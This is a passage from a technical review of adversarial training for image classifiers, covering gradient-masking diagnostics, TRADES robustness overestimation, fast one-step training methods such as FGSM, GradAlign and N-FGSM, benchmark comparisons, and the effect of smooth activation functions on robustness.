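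The image–boundary cosine may be more useful than Gomes's ranking suggests. Among the 25 networks, it is lowest for gradient clipping, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, which also have the three largest gaps between PGD and AutoAttack. Gomes ranked the measures by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, which favors measures that detect masking against one-step attacks. Three networks are too few to establish that the cosine detects masking against PGD, but it would be worth testing on more.

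A high cosine doesn't measure robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared small Fashion-MNIST networks trained with 20-step PGD at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The networks had similar loss curves and gradient cosines during an attack, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of attack steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better.

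### Why the checklist is not enough

Researchers began to use the five warning signs as a test, claiming that a defense did not rely on masking if it showed none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) refuted this with a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

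Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. At ε = 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD-10, and one with noise in its weights kept 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had seemed to raise robustness by almost ten points but had actually lowered it by about six. On a transformer trained on all 1,000 classes, an apparent gain of four points became a loss of about one. The noisy networks still had some robustness from adversarial training, so masking explains the apparent gain but not all of their accuracy under attack.

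Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that this would still miss some cases. Averaging has no effect on a network without randomness, and Naseer and colleagues found that defenses with label smoothing generally pass the checklist too.

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing the attack instead. They choose one clean image and sample some points well inside the box around it and others on the box's surface. They then replace the network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every sampled surface point is a known adversarial example for the clean image. They then run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. A random search with a similar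 number of queries shows how hard these examples are to find.

The attacks used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Later work had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Stronger attacks that break these defenses pass the test. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation, because an attack may find the planted examples and still miss adversarial examples in the original network.

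Other checks monitor an attack for problems as it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six automatic indicators, each with a suggested fix, and tests them on more than 15 models. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes planting probes during training, because an average over a test set can hide the most vulnerable inputs.

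AutoAttack combines several of these ideas and is the best single test in common use, but it can miss vulnerabilities. Talluri cites an attack that did more damage on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets networks where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and sends the search in a poor direction. AutoAttack is also weak against random noise. When Naseer and colleagues added noise to every input at test time, FAB and Square largely failed, while an attack with outside guidance succeeded.

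### TRADES

Training with ten attack steps does not rule out masking. TRADES, a common alternative to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, minimizes

E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The attack therefore looks for the change to the image that moves the output furthest from the clean output, without using the label. A larger β puts more weight on robustness.

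In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255, β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. They counted a run as masked if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square by at least eight percentage points. Seven of the ten runs, which differed only in random seed, met this criterion. The table compares two of the runs, in percent.

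| Run | Clean images | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Masked | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The masked run had higher clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy than the other run but was half as robust, so choosing between them on those two figures would have meant picking the less robust network.

Masking depended heavily on β, batch size and learning rate. With β = 1, all ten runs were masked at every batch size. With β = 3, all ten were masked at a batch size of 128 and none at 512. With β = 6, one of ten was masked at 128 and none at larger sizes. Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 at β = 3 and a batch size of 128 eliminated the masking. Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was masked at β = 1 and none at higher values.

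In the masked runs, the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images suddenly narrowed, and in some epochs the network did better on the attacked images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same symptom with FGSM. To find the cause, Li, Liang and colleagues kept the TRADES training loss but replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the labels. The overestimation disappeared, which suggests that the attack on KL divergence caused it, but clean accuracy fell by about three points compared with regular runs.

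PGD-10 accuracy barely changed when the masking began, but FOSC rose sharply and the cosine between PGD steps fell in the same epoch. As a remedy, if FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise produces large weight updates that can move the network out of the region where attacks stall. The program also does not save checkpoints with a high FOSC. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with the regular runs, and the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5.

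Better training settings may be a simpler solution than the alarm. With β = 6 and a learning rate that fell twice during training, none of three runs was masked, and they averaged 24.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The alarm is still useful because the safe settings for a new data set aren't known in advance. Masking became more common with adversarial weight perturbation, a method meant to smooth the loss with respect to the weights, and all ten runs at β = 3 were masked.

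### Label smoothing

Naseer and colleagues deliberately trained a network to mask its gradients. Their method, Mask-AT, moves each image by a random amount of up to six times the budget, takes one FGSM step and clips the result back into the box. It then trains on smoothed labels that give the correct class a target probability of only 25% and divide the rest among the other nine classes.

Without label smoothing, the network had no robustness, and a 20-step PGD attack correctly showed 0% accuracy. With smoothing, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. The multi-step test failed to detect the masking because the network was trained against a one-step attack. Training against a ten-step attack instead removed most of the masking.

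One test for gradient masking guides the attack with a second network that does not mask its gradients. The attack changes the image so that the target's output moves toward the second network's output on the attacked image and away from the target's own output on the clean one. A larger Mask-AT network kept 29.7% accuracy after 50 steps of this attack, compared with 72.9% after 100 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 1.6% and 39.5%. A network trained with ten-step PGD and fairly heavy label smoothing kept 44.7% under the guided attack and 46.8% under PGD on CIFAR-10, so label smoothing alone does not cause a large overestimate of robustness.

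Their mathematical explanation, that smoothed labels always produce weaker training gradients, is less convincing than the experiment. If a network already gives the correct class a probability of 1, an ordinary label produces a gradient of zero and a smoothed label does not. More likely, the smoothing interacts with the weak one-step attack, which lets the network flatten its loss close to each image without lowering it throughout the box.

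### What a training run should log

The useful signal that takes the least compute is the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations on a fixed batch of held-out images. It is worth computing about every hundred batches in a one-step run, because Pan saw it fall a few hundred batches before robustness did.

After each epoch, the program should measure accuracy on about 1,000 held-out images, both clean and under the training attack. It should also run PGD with at least ten steps, because three steps gave misleading results after a collapse. While running PGD, it should record FOSC, which needs only gradients that PGD already computes. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by a screening tool that includes FOSC were masked, but this figure doesn't show how many masked networks the tool misses. A short run of Square on the images that PGD failed to break adds a check that doesn't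 depend on gradients.

| Training attack | PGD, ten or more steps | Square | Cosine and FOSC | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Breaks few images that PGD missed | Cosine steady, FOSC low | Robustness is probably improving |
| Accuracy jumps | Accuracy falls toward zero | Accuracy falls | FGSM–PGD cosine falls toward zero | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Accuracy rises, sometimes above clean accuracy | Accuracy steady or higher | Breaks many images that PGD missed | FOSC jumps, step cosine falls | Masking against multi-step attacks, as with TRADES |
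| Accuracy rises on training images only | Accuracy falls on new images | Accuracy falls on new images | Little change | Robust overfitting |
| Accuracy low | Accuracy near zero | Accuracy low | FGSM–PGD cosine low | No robustness, as in ordinary training |
| Accuracy unusually high | Accuracy unusually high | Breaks few images that PGD missed | Cosine below that of similar robust networks | Unresolved, as with feature scattering |

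A gap of a few points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is normal. The regular TRADES runs averaged 4.3 points, so the eight-point warning threshold for Square is reasonable.

Every checkpoint that might become the final model needs to be tested with the full AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over many random draws if the model is randomized. If the results don't settle whether the model is robust or masking its gradients, the next steps are a transfer attack from a normally trained network, a guided attack, and the planted-example test on whichever attack produced the high score.

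## Keeping a one-step attack accurate

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation when the loss is linear in the small box of allowed perturbations around an input. If training keeps the loss nearly linear there, one step can be almost as effective as ten.

A short calculation shows how nearly linear the loss has to be. Compare the gradient at x with the gradient elsewhere in the box, add up the absolute differences over all coordinates, and call the largest such total γ. The loss at any allowed change then differs from its linear prediction by at most εγ. FGSM maximizes the linear prediction exactly, so its shortfall can't exceed twice that error:

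shortfall of FGSM ≤ 2εγ

For model B, the one-number example from earlier, γ is 0.14 at ε = 0.05, so the loss FGSM reaches is at most 0.014 below the maximum. At ε = 1, γ is 7.4 and the bound is 14.8, which is too large to be useful. Raising ε usually raises γ too, so a recipe that works at 4/255 can fail at 16/255.

A one-step attack is accurate from the start of training, so the recipes below have to preserve that accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, measured the cosine between the loss gradients at each image and at a random point in its box. The average was 0.85 for an untrained 18-layer network and 0.95 just before FGSM training collapsed, then fell to 0.05 within an epoch. Until the collapse, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's.

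### Random starts and step size

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point η in the box:

δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Starting point in training | Step size α | Clean images | PGD |
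|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

Training with seven PGD steps reached 50.7%, almost five points more than the best one-step version. Wong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that defenders don't need strong attacks during training. Their best evidence that the robustness was real comes from small MNIST networks, where a solver could compute it exactly at ε = 0.1. The solver certified 96.8% of test images for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Gradient masking can't inflate those figures, but this ε was only a third of the value used in training, which the solver couldn't handle.

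They also reported training a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with about 83 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut seven-step PGD training to 17.5 minutes. Switching to one step then made training a little under three times faster.

In a test by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the network didn't need training examples from inside the box. They ran PGD-10 training with every finished perturbation pushed out to a corner, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. They were testing Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps because training has to cover the inside of the box, whereas plain FGSM only produces perturbations at its corners.

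Their own explanation, that a random start shortens the perturbation, comes with a formula. Averaged over random starts, the root-mean-square change to each input number is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255 this comes to about 7/255, while plain FGSM changes every number by 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the shorter perturbation makes the attack more accurate. With α = 16/255 the formula gives exactly 8/255, because a step of 2ε moves every coordinate to the edge of the box wherever it started. This matches the zero in the last row of the table.

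If length is what matters, a shorter step without any randomness should work as well as a random start. With each run stopped early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% reached with a random start, while plain FGSM reached 36.4%.

A random start therefore only raises the budget at which training fails. In CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy at 10/255. Shortening the step further does not solve the problem, because the attack then never reaches the outer part of the box and the network stays weaker there.

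The results on ImageNet are contradictory. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network with random starts collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. With a similar setup, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found the reverse in *Make Some Noise* (2022), with 16.5% for random starts and 0.1% without them. Repeating ImageNet runs takes a lot of compute, and which method collapsed may well have been due to chance.

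### Reusing the backward pass

The method from *Adversarial Training for Free!* makes a different saving. One backward pass can produce the gradient for the image and the gradient for the weights together, and Free training uses both at once:

δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

θ ← θ − (learning rate) · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Both lines use gradients computed at the old δ. The program repeats the two lines on the same batch, typically eight times on CIFAR-10, and then carries the last perturbation over to the next batch. It makes one eighth as many passes through the data, so the total computation matches ordinary training.

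Free training's eight repeats differ from an eight-step attack because each step has the full length ε and the weights change after every step, so the network always trains on a perturbation computed for slightly older weights. Each new batch also starts from a perturbation computed for other images. Wong and colleagues saw no reason for this to be a good starting point, and in their experiments a random one did slightly better. With the same schedule and numerical precision, Free training reached 46.2% in 21 minutes, and their one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

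Free training also collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 as 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, each of the five networks trained at 12/255 gave every image the same class.

### Aligning the gradients

To find out what makes the loss nonlinear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a tiny network with only four filters until it collapsed. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. When they set it to zero, the average gradient cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they couldn't trace the problem to particular filters, so they penalized its symptom. Their method, GradAlign, trains on

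L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is again a random point in the box. On CIFAR-10 they set λ to 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and to 2 at 16/255.

The penalty contains input gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

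It did prevent the collapse. These are their accuracies under 50-step PGD, in percent, without early stopping:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 24.0 |
| PGD-2 | 48.4 | 9.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.8 | 29.8 | 47.0 | 31.3 |
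| PGD-10 | 50.0 | 33.2 | 52.1 | 38.3 |

With a gradient-alignment penalty, training on a one-step attack gives accuracy close to that of ten-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but ten points lower on SVHN at the same budget. The penalty doesn't seem to cause that gap, since adding it to PGD-2 training barely changed the result. A second attack step raised accuracy from 42.1% to 47.0%, so the one-step search probably still missed some adversarial examples on SVHN, even with aligned gradients.

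### Changing the attack instead of the loss

FGSM moves a coordinate whose gradient is almost zero as far as one with a large gradient, even though a tiny change in the weights could flip the sign of the near-zero gradient. *ZeroGrad* leaves such coordinates out of the step by setting the smallest gradient entries to zero, 35% of them on CIFAR-10. Under the linear approximation, this lowers the loss the attack reaches by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values dropped, which is small. ZeroGrad reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, the same as GradAlign, without GradAlign's second differentiation. The companion method MultiGrad keeps only the coordinates whose gradient has the same sign from three random starts, and reached 47.9%.

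*SORA* adjusts the length of the step. Let g be the gradient before the step, g′ the gradient after it and p the signs of g. The ratio r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁ is the share of the original slope that remains at the end of the step. For a loss with constant curvature, the best step size has the form

α* = α₀ / (1 − r), up to a maximum of 2ε

*SORA* uses α₀ = 0.02, or about 5/255. α* is about 10/255 if half the slope remains and 5/255 if none remains. Computing g′ for each batch before attacking it would require another pass, so the program uses a running average of r from earlier batches, whose gradients it already has. It then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for every color value.

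On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rule chose the maximum step almost throughout, which suggests that the loss there is close to linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, it kept changing the step. *SORA* reports that removing the adaptive step on PathMNIST reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%.

### Noise around the input

The length explanation runs into trouble with N-FGSM, the method that de Jorge and colleagues proposed. It adds strong noise to the image, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and doesn't clip the result back into the box:

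x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with every entry of η between −2ε and 2ε

With α = ε, a color value can move by as much as 3ε. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square change is √(7/3) · ε, or about 12/255 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 7/255 for the usual random start. The gradient step alone is as long as in plain FGSM. N-FGSM stayed robust on CIFAR-10 up to 16/255 and matched GradAlign with about a third of the computation, although by the length argument it should collapse sooner than plain FGSM or FGSM with the usual random start.

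FGSM training without noise ended at 0% robust accuracy at every step size tested, so larger perturbations don't explain why adding noise helps. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% and a step of 1.5ε gave 0%, so a longer step needs more noise. Clipping the perturbations also hurt, because it cut off part of the gradient step and left them more like random noise.

De Jorge and colleagues think that the noise smooths the loss. A second-order approximation shows how it could. Averaged over noise with entries between −k and k, the loss is roughly

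L(θ, x, y) + (k²/6) · Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

Training on noisy inputs penalizes upward curvature, and doubling the noise makes the penalty four times as strong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion may still be right that a shorter step is more accurate on a given network, but N-FGSM changes the network so that a long step becomes accurate too.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first compared the network's outputs, instead of gradients, on two attacked images, one computed from the clean image and one from a noisy copy. This took about half as long as GradAlign and did slightly better. Then they dropped the comparison and trained only on the attacked noisy copy. At 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 29.4%, about the same as with GradAlign. Three other ways of varying the training images, by cutting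 out or blending parts of them, all ended at 0%, so extra variety in the data doesn't explain the effect.

The noise level still needs some tuning. De Jorge and colleagues had to double it for a wider network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and had to raise the noise or shorten the step in some SVHN runs. The gap between their method and PGD-10 training also widened as the budget grew.

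### Tying clean and attacked outputs together

Another group of methods penalizes differences between the network's outputs. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, designed one such penalty to counter gradient masking. They found that the raw class scores for FGSM and multi-step examples diverged after about 8,000 updates of FGSM training but stayed close during PGD training. Their penalty is the distance between these scores, which requires running a multi-step attack on only some of the training images. A network can't keep this penalty low just by defeating FGSM, because the multi-step examples would then produce different scores.

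NuAT compares attacked images with clean ones. It puts the outputs for a whole batch into a matrix, one row per image, and minimizes

CE(f(X), Y) + λ · ‖ f(X′) − f(X) ‖_*

Here X is the clean batch, Y its labels and X′ the batch after a one-step attack. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is larger when the rows point in different directions. If an attack changes the scores of two images by (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0), the nuclear norm is 0.42. If it changes them by (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), the norm is 0.6, although each change is as long as before. NuAT therefore penalizes an attack that changes different images' scores in different directions more heavily than the Euclidean length would. NuAT needs extra passes for the clean images but no double backpropagation.

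Tying outputs together is not enough to keep the attack accurate. De Jorge and colleagues found that NuAT and GAT, a related method that uses the Euclidean length, both collapsed at larger budgets with their default settings. Both usually stayed robust when combined with N-FGSM's noise. At 10/255, GAT alone reached 43.3%, N-FGSM alone 41.6% and the combination 45.0%, so the penalty and the noise each helped.

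### The recipes under equal conditions

Papers use different networks, schedules and attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao removed most of those differences in their April 2026 benchmark. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 on a single 100-epoch schedule, with three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracies in percent, and the spread is the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy between runs.

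| Method | Clean images | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Spread | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2 | 42.5 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 5.3 | 32 |
| Free | 75.2 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 0.2 | 33 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 2.2 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 0.6 | 94 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 0.2 | 49 |
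| SSAT | 84.8 | 51.5 | 38.3 | 1.6 | 35 |
| ELLE | 77.8 | 47.2 | 32.5 | 25.3 | 49 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.4 | 54.2 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 117 |

Plain FGSM's 37.3% is the accuracy of its best checkpoint, saved before the collapse. The one-step methods all used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the 50.5% in the last row rather than the 44.3% that multi-step training scored without averaging.

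On this test, the best one-step methods do nearly as well as multi-step training. NuAT is 0.4 points behind multi-step training, which takes 2.4 times as long. N-FGSM is within 0.2 points of GradAlign and takes about a third of the time, so there is little reason to use GradAlign's double backpropagation here.

NuAT's result doesn't carry over to harder data. It came second among all the methods on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, with 14.4% under AutoAttack against 16.6% for plain FGSM and 26.9% for multi-step training. On Tiny ImageNet it was last again, with 10.2% against 14.9% for FGSM and 19.8% for multi-step training. Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly the same across the data sets, but NuAT's clearly changes. N-FGSM did much better than NuAT, with 24.9% on CIFAR-100 and 18.8% on Tiny ImageNet. GradAlign took ten hours on Tiny ImageNet, two hours longer than multi-step training,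 and reached 17.9%.

LIET, which removes label information from the attack, was the best one-step method on both harder datasets. It reached 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.9% on Tiny ImageNet, about the same as multi-step training. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

### Better search or a flatter path

A penalty can keep a one-step attack accurate throughout the box of allowed perturbations, or it can merely flatten the loss along the attack's direction. Both effects lower the loss during training, but only an accurate attack can find the remaining weaknesses so that training can remove them.

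GradAlign seems mostly to improve the attack's search. It compares gradients at random points, not along the attack's path, and it ignores their size, so flattening the loss doesn't reduce the penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM with a penalty on the gradient's length. At 8/255 this worked almost as well as GradAlign, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 13.6% and varied widely between runs, while GradAlign's was a steady 28.9%. A penalty on the change in the gradient between the image and the FGSM point, which depends on both size and direction, gave 25.4%.

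AutoAttack results at the usual budget of 8/255 support this reading. The GradAlign network's accuracy was 47.6% under PGD and 44.5% under AutoAttack, a drop of three points, while the random-start network's accuracy dropped by just over two. At 16/255, the GradAlign network's accuracy dropped by eight points, but Niu and colleagues found the same drop with noise alone, so the penalty probably didn't cause it.

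SSAT shows what can happen when training covers only points along the attack's path. It tries several fractions of the FGSM step and trains on the smallest one that fools the network. This should prevent the region of misclassified points that forms between the image and the FGSM point after a collapse. But in Pan and Yao's benchmark, its accuracy fell from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points, compared with four for multi-step training. The small spread means this happened in all three runs. Training on milder examples may partly explain SSAT's weakness, but that alone wouldn't explain why 50 steps of PGD missed so many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

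Random noise also has limits, since adding it around an image evidently doesn't keep the loss nearly linear for every kind of data. On PathMNIST, *SORA* reports that N-FGSM kept 74.9% accuracy on clean images but only 1.9% under AutoAttack, while *SORA*'s own method kept 35.5% under the same attack. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the winning method, but *SORA* also reports a search for better settings for the older methods, which found none that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

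ELLE is the clearest warning, because its penalty targets linearity directly. It takes a point between two random points in the box and compares the loss there with a linear interpolation of the losses at those two points, which avoids double backpropagation. Its low average and wide spread in the benchmark probably come from one collapsed run out of three, which PGD-10 failed to detect.

A longer PGD attack would not have fully exposed the failure. If the other two runs succeeded equally, the reported figures imply that the failed network still scored about 37% under PGD-50, so fifty steps missed adversarial examples for about a third of the test images. ELLE did well in other settings, with a spread of only 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, and *SORA* lists it among the few older methods that stayed robust on PathMNIST. Its penalty therefore often works, but a developer who trains one network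 and tests it only with PGD could easily end up with a failed network and not notice.

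## Smooth activation functions and harder training examples

GradAlign and similar penalties push the loss toward linearity during training. A developer can also change the network by replacing the activation function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero, and the gradient that an attack follows depends on the slopes of all the units.

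### How the kink misleads an attack

The backward pass multiplies the gradient at each unit by the slope of that unit's activation function. A ReLU unit's slope is 1 at an input of 0.05 but 0 at −0.05, so at −0.05 the gradient contains no information about what would happen if the unit switched on.

A common smooth substitute is softplus, where α sets how sharply the curve bends:

s(x) = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

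With α = 10, the slope is 0.38 at an input of −0.05 and 0.62 at 0.05. Far from zero, it is almost the same as ReLU's. The smooth slope is the probability that a ReLU unit would be on after a random shift of its input, drawn from a logistic distribution (with a standard deviation of 0.18 when α = 10).

A small example shows how this can change an attack. Suppose an attacker may change one number by any δ between −0.2 and 0.2, and the loss is

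1 + 4 · ReLU(δ − 0.05) − ReLU(δ + 0.5)

At δ = 0 the loss is 0.5. The first unit is off, so only the second contributes to the slope, which is −1. FGSM moves to δ = −0.2, where the loss is 0.7, but the maximum is 0.9, at δ = 0.2. With softplus slopes, the first unit contributes 4 × 0.38 and the total slope is about 0.5, so the same step goes to δ = 0.2 instead. More steps with ReLU slopes would not help, because the slope is −1 all the way to the left edge.

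The kink also affects training directly. If a training example gives a unit an input of −0.05, the weights feeding that unit get no update from the example through it, although a tiny change to them would switch the unit on.

### Separating the attack from the weight update

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) measured these two effects separately in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with a one-step attack at ε = 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. The network used ReLU in the forward pass, so its outputs and loss were those of an ordinary ReLU network, but the backward pass used the slopes of softplus with α = 10. Athalye and colleagues had used the same kind of substitution to break thermometer encoding.

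They made this substitution in the attack's backward pass, in the one for the weights, or in both.

| Smooth slopes used for | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.0 | – |
| The attack | 34.5 | 1.5 |
| The weight update | 35.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 36.9 | 3.9 |

Smoothing only the attack's gradients also lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.5 points, as one would expect if the training examples had become harder. But harder examples explain only 28% to 38% of the 3.9-point gain, since they add 1.5 points on their own and 1.1 on top of the better weight updates. The rest comes from how the network learns from its examples.

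This matters to the usual argument for strong training attacks, which assumes that once an attack has found a damaging change, the weight gradient there shows how to reduce the damage. On this network, improving the weight gradient helped more than improving the attack.

For comparison, a second attack step added only 0.6 points. Improving the gradients for a single step therefore helped more than adding a step with the original gradients, and it required almost no extra computation. The example above suggests that this is because a second step that relies on the same misleading slopes can continue in the wrong direction.

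### Replacing ReLU altogether

Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions in both passes, which changes the network's outputs as well as its gradients. Every smooth function they tried raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points. Softplus gave the smallest gain, to 38.7%. The best was SiLU, also called Swish:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

It raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, at 69.7%. The 9.3-point gain is more than twice what smooth gradients achieved in a ReLU network, so most of it depends on the new function or on how that function interacts with training.

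Smoothness isn't the only difference between the two functions. SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, while ReLU discards them, and a network might benefit from the extra information. To control for this, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs and, for positive ones, equals

x − (1/α) · ln(αx + 1)

Its slope starts at 0 and rises gradually toward 1. This function reached 40.3%, so 7.3 of the 9.3 points can be gained without any response to negative inputs.

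They also compared two functions that respond to negative inputs. ELU returns x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope jumps at zero unless α = 1. CELU uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, which removes the jump for every α. As α rose above 1, robustness fell much more with ELU than with CELU. Because the two functions are otherwise similar, this is good evidence that a jump in the slope harms robustness on this task.

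### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proposed a different explanation. They define an activation function's curvature as the maximum of its second derivative, which measures how fast its slope changes. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

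W₁ᵀ · diag( σ″(W₁x) ∘ w₂ ) · W₁

where ∘ multiplies the entries of two vectors one by one. A larger σ″ therefore tends to make the network's output bend more sharply as the input changes.

They connect this to robustness with a lower bound on the Euclidean length of the smallest change that flips the answer. If c is the score's distance from the decision threshold, g the gradient of the score and ν the largest curvature in any direction, that length is at least

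(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero and 0.5 when ν = 4. The bound relies on an accurate quadratic approximation of the score, and lower curvature increases it only if c and g stay the same. A different activation function may well change both during training. Singla and colleagues present the calculation as intuition, not proof.

Their experiments used a stronger training attack than those of Xie and colleagues. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs, and tested them with 20 PGD steps from five random starts. The table gives robust accuracies in percent for the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images.

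| Activation | Curvature | Training images, end | Test images, end | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| ReLU | Not defined | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

Robust overfitting shrinks with low curvature. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images is 33.2 points for ReLU and 7.2 for SiLU. But almost all of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the training images, and SiLU's best checkpoint is 1.7 points less robust than ReLU's. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training well ahead, with 24.3% against 18.8%, but the best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 25.8% and 25.9%. On these data sets, low curvature mainly removes the need to stop training at the right moment.

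Singla and colleagues showed that smoothness isn't necessary for this effect. Leaky ReLU has a kink but multiplies negative inputs by a constant k instead of setting them to zero. With k = 0.5, its slope jumps by half as much as ReLU's, and the accuracy gap between training and test images fell to 4.0 points. Final test accuracy was 48.7%, slightly lower than with ReLU.

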